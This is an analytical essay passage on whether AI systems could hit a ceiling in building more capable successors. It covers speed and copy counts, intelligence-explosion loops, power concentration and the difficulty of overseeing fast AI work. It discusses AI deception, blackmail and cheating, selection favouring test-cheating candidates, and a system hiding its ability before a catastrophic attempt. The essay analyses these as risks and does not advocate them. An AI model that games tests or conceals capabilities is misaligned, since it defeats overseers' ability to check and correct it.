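*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick the low-hanging apples. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, or about 4 per cent per step. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

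METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars. The plateau may be the kind of gap Kelly describes, which the next model could cross, or a sign that agents can find only a certain type of improvement.

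A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at speeding up algorithms, where tests are quick and clear, without becoming much better at choosing research directions or at work outside computing. The chain would then continue by one measure of capability and stall by others.

### Limits of physics and limits of building

Physics limits every system, no matter who or what built it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and only so much matter and energy is within reach. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Estimates for the human brain vary widely, but 10^15 operations a second is a common middle figure.

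If ability rose in proportion to the number of operations, a chain that started at the level of the brain and gained 10 per cent per generation could continue for about 850 generations before reaching Lloyd's limit. If each tenfold increase in computing adds only a fixed amount of ability, as Thorstad's examples suggest, the chain has room for about 35 such additions. Kelly doubts that we can convert one kind of limit into the other at all. He notes that the internet does more computing than a brain but isn't intelligent in the way we want.

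Logic also sets limits, as the theorem about compilers shows, but a builder needs to find only one usable improvement, not every possible one.

A ceiling on building can be far below all of these limits. The chain with halving gains stalls at 121 even if physics allows a million. Such a ceiling also applies only to a particular chain, so a different builder, or the same one with new data or a new method, might get past it. Chimpanzees cannot build anything as intelligent as themselves, but physics allows greater intelligence, since evolution produced people.

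## What a ceiling on successor-building would imply

A ceiling limits how capable any one system in a chain of successors can become. It doesn't limit how many copies of that system people can run or how fast each copy works, so machines that never outdo the best human researchers could still change the world a great deal.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind could far exceed ours. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, they are:

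1. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
2. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at tasks that they can divide up.
3. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it may be no better or faster than people at the work they can do.

Making one worker faster has a different effect from adding more workers. Someone who reads and types ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also spend time communicating, though they may benefit from having members who know different things.

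Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually produce the others, so all three could do the same tasks in the long run. A ceiling would make this false, because fast or numerous minds at the ceiling could not build a mind of higher quality. But a million copies working together are a different builder from one copy, as a civilisation is from a lone human, so they may succeed in building a better system even if one copy fails.

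### A million copies at ten times human speed

Suppose the ceiling is at the level of a good human researcher. A company runs a million copies of a system at that level, and each copy gets through a researcher's normal year of work in a tenth of a year. If the copies never have to wait for equipment or results, they do

1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million researcher-years of work a year.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that there are roughly ten million human researchers. A company whose machines did the work of another ten million would therefore double the world's research labour, even if no machine were more capable than a human researcher.

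The number of copies is an assumption that matters a great deal. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, argues that the world would hardly change at first if human-level AI were so expensive that people could run only a few copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million human-equivalent workers for 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, and comes from comparing the amount of text OpenAI's models produce with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes in a day. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

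The work also involves waiting for experiments. A project might have 20 rounds, each taking nine months of thought and three months of experiment. People would need 20 years to finish it. Researchers who think ten times as fast would need six and a half years, and researchers who think a thousand times as fast would still need about five. More copies of these researchers would help only if they could run some of the experiments side by side.

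Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years' progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and cells take time to grow.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. He blames limited attention, since nobody can read most of what scientists publish. Others replied that ideas had become harder to find. If they are right, science needed today's larger workforce just to maintain the old rate of discovery, and an even larger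 one would speed it up.

Doubling the supply of researchers once wouldn't have a dramatic effect by anyone's estimate. Forethought estimates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress. But a company at the ceiling could keep adding computers and reduce the computing power each copy needs. In Forethought's conservative scenario, computing power for running AI doubles each year and efficiency rises 2.5-fold, so AI research grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. No system has to become cleverer than a person for this to happen. However, the calculation assumes that efficiency can keep improving for ten years while quality cannot, and a ceiling might well stop both.

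### Which routes stay open

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three loops through which AI could help produce more or better AI. They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements, and call their numbers very rough.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps speeding progress up | Possible gain before physical limits |
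|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months, to make enough new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production, from mining to factories | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 times |

The probabilities exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last loop needs robots that can do nearly all the work of an industrial economy, and it could gain another factor of a billion if people captured all the Sun's energy.

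If the software loop stalls, the chip-design and factory loops can continue. Together they could multiply computing power by a hundred billion, which would let the company in the example run a hundred billion times as many copies of the same system. If chip designs reach a physical limit, factories can still make more of the best design. If a shortage of materials or a treaty stops factory construction, software and chip designs can still improve. A stalled loop may also restart, since new kinds of chips allow further gains from software written for them.

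To convert these gains into ability, Davidson and colleagues assume that every thousandfold increase in effective compute brings another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That assumption would fail if there were a ceiling on quality. At the ceiling, more chips would only allow AI systems to run faster and in greater numbers, though the total amount of work they do could still rise enormously.

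The slowest loop is still at an early stage. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts production of humanoid robots at roughly 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months. At that rate, yearly production would pass a billion in about eight years, though few industries grow that fast for that long. People could do the physical work in the meantime. *The industrial explosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI could first direct human manual workers and make them nearly as productive as today's best workers. This would need no advance in robotics.

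### A ceiling at about human level

The economist Robin Hanson describes a world with this ceiling in detail in *The Age of Em*. He imagines that people scan human brains and run them on fast computers. The emulated minds are recognisably human, but anyone can train one to do a job and copy it a million times. He thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks. It now doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, so even a monthly doubling would be 180 times as fast.

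He expects such a change because of economic history. *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) argues that the economy grew steadily while people lived by foraging, then by farming, then by industry, and that growth became more than a hundred times faster at each change. This pattern has only two examples, the shifts to farming and to industry. The conclusion that human-level minds could bring rapid change is more secure than the figure of a few weeks, because it requires only that copies be cheap and have enough useful work to do.

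A ceiling would prevent any system from pulling far ahead of the others in quality, since rivals could reach it too. The advantage would go to whoever had the most computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that no leading developer is close to having a majority of them, although OpenAI and Anthropic may take a much larger share within a few years.

Companies with equally capable AIs could still have unequal power. Forethought estimates that the number of AI workers the world's computers could support has been growing about 25-fold a year. If two companies grow at that rate and one is six months behind, it has a fifth as many workers as the leader. The leader could also widen its lead by using its larger workforce to earn money for more chips.

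People could probably still understand any single piece of work by a system at this level, as they can a colleague's, but the quantity would make checking difficult. If checking a piece of work takes a twentieth of the time it took to do, checking the million copies' output would occupy half a million people full-time. Copies could check one another, but they would tend to make the same mistakes.

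Forethought illustrates the problem of speed by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide in 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course. People might therefore understand their machines perfectly well but no longer be able to correct them in time. They could prevent this by making the machines wait for approval, but anyone who did so would fall behind competitors who didn't.

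### A ceiling moderately above human level

Suppose systems can surpass the best researchers by as much as those researchers surpass average ones, but no further. This ceiling would differ significantly from one at human level, because when experiments are scarce, better researchers can make progress that adding more researchers can't.

If a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a year, and its researchers choose well enough for one in 100 to lead to a discovery, it will make about ten discoveries a year. A million more researchers with the same judgement would propose many more experiments, but the laboratory would still run only 1,000 and make about ten discoveries. A system that chose well enough for three in 100 to lead to discoveries would make about 30.

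Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of computers should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, because the same computers could be running experiments. This seems too strong, because even a researcher of ordinary ability might choose better experiments after spending a thousand times as long on the choice. Forethought makes that argument about science in general. Its strength depends on whether the existing evidence is enough to predict which experiments will succeed.

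In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, AI research speeds up quickly through software alone, then slows after about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. A moderate ceiling on quality could produce the same early burst, but the later expansion would add more systems without making them smarter.

A leader's advantage in quality would be temporary. In the chain whose gains halve with each generation, a developer at generation 3 has a system at 118.4, while a rival two generations behind has one at 110. When the leader reaches generation 10, a rival still two generations behind trails by less than a tenth of a point. This is reassuring only if the leader does nothing decisive with its early advantage. Before its rivals caught up, it might buy up the supply of chips, or find and exploit weaknesses in their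 computers.

People could no longer do some of the work themselves, but they could still use it safely wherever they had a good way to check it. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, and Stockfish's developers rely on results to judge moves they don't understand. Nobody has such a check for a 20-year economic plan. People might accept the plan because the system's earlier advice had worked, as most of us do with doctors.

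Understanding a system is also different from being able to correct it. People can switch off a machine whose reasoning they don't understand, as long as they don't depend on it for electricity or food. If the ceiling is moderate, people's dependence on their systems might matter more than how intelligent those systems are.

### A ceiling far above human level

If the ceiling is very high, it has no effect on the part of the chain that people would live through. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI progress could eventually be 100 times as fast as in recent years, with effective compute doubling about every day. They offer this as a theoretical possibility, based partly on the fact that a population of fruit flies can double its number of brains within days. That comparison is limited, because building a chip factory requires permission and fruit fly brains can't run arbitrary programs.

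Progress could be slow even with a high ceiling, since each generation might take decades. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, and the height of the ceiling only determines how long an acceleration could last.

Even a very capable system would find some things harder to build than others. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but seldom about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes starting with a billion AIs, each at least equal to the top human experts, and working out whether they could build a given technology within a few years. If they could, a billion smarter AIs could too; if not, anyone who still expects the technology to arrive quickly would have to explain what the AIs' greater ability would add.

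One system is most likely to pull far ahead if the ceiling is high and progress comes through software. Its owner can keep improving it on computers the owner already has, and the system won't soon reach a limit that would let followers catch up. Davidson and colleagues think power could then become concentrated in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States. If progress also depends on better chips, the leader needs suppliers in places like Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it depends on the whole industrial economy, power would be more widely spread, and countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would matter more.

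The concentration isn't certain even with software alone. A program is easy to copy, so a rival that stole it could quickly close a large gap if it had enough computers to run it.

With a higher ceiling, people would probably lose the ability to follow their systems' work sooner. They could use each generation of systems to check the next, but after a few generations they would be relying on checks they couldn't repeat. A much more capable system might also be much better at teaching, and could perhaps explain its work in terms people could follow. Whether people should believe those explanations would depend on the system's goals, which are harder to check than a proof.

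### Growing what nobody can design

A builder that can't design a more capable successor may still be able to let one emerge by selection, as Kelly's fifth kind of mind does. In The Technium, he imagines a fourth or fifth generation having to switch to this method. Builders that reached the ceiling on design would then stop understanding what they made.

AI developers already work partly in this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes training a model as more like "growing" something than building it, and he lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours that researchers have found in AI systems. The developers wrote the training program, but they did not deliberately put those behaviours in.

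Selection keeps any candidate that passes the test, even one that passes by cheating. Suppose a builder produces 10,000 candidates and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. If 1 per cent of the candidates cheat, and cheating earns a perfect score, the 100 survivors may all be cheats. A designer who understood each candidate would have noticed, but a builder that can't design such systems can judge them only by their scores, unless it can examine how they work afterwards.

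An intelligence may be able to understand a successor it could not have designed, because studying a thing is often easier than inventing it. Biologists have learned a great deal about eyes and immune systems, which they could not have designed. Design also does not guarantee understanding, since programmers who inherit a large old program often struggle to understand it. But biologists have had centuries to study organisms that mostly were not changing, while a company racing its competitors may start training its next system before it understands the last one.

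Selection might have its own ceiling, because it needs a check that still works on candidates more capable than the builder. Chess has such a check, but much other work doesn't. Selection can also require a great many candidates, though a builder that chooses its starting point and its tests well should need far fewer than evolution did.

### From threshold to risk

If AI follows the pattern Bostrom sees in human evolution, the first system able to build its successor may be barely able to do it, and the same may be true of the first system able to do great harm.

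People who expect danger only from a superintelligence could then have very little warning. The dangerous system would look much like the harmless one before it, and would still make obvious mistakes at other tasks. It would probably also make mistakes in building a successor, including mistakes about the successor's goals, that a more capable builder would catch.

But flaws can provide a warning too. Suppose a barely capable system has a 1 per cent chance of success each time it attempts something catastrophic. There is then an 82 per cent chance that its first 20 attempts all fail, and people who notice the failures can respond. A system with a 90 per cent chance will probably succeed the first time. So the barely capable system is less frightening, unless there are many copies of it. If 1,000 copies each make one independent attempt, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

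A large overshoot means the first system is more competent and has fewer flaws to give it away. How much warning people get depends on what caused the overshoot. If systems have been above the threshold for two years without using the ability, people have had two years to discover it by testing, but they have had no time if one large training run takes developers from well below the threshold to well above it. A capable system might also delay on purpose because its chances were improving, and conceal its ability while it waited, in which case the delay would give people no warning.

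The threshold for building a successor may also differ from the threshold for doing great harm. Suppose building a successor takes a capability of 100 and doing great harm takes 130. A chain that starts at 100 and gains 10 per cent per generation passes 130 in its third generation, so people who see the first successor have two more generations in which to act. At three months each, that is half a year. If the gains halve each generation, the chain stalls at about 121 and never reaches the threshold for harm. If that threshold is 80 instead, a system could do great harm before any system could build a successor, and the height of the ceiling would not affect that danger.

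The threshold for harm also depends on what the system already controls. A program that already runs a power grid needs much less ability to cause a blackout than one that has to break in first. People who connect more equipment to their AI systems therefore lower the threshold, even if the systems stay the same.
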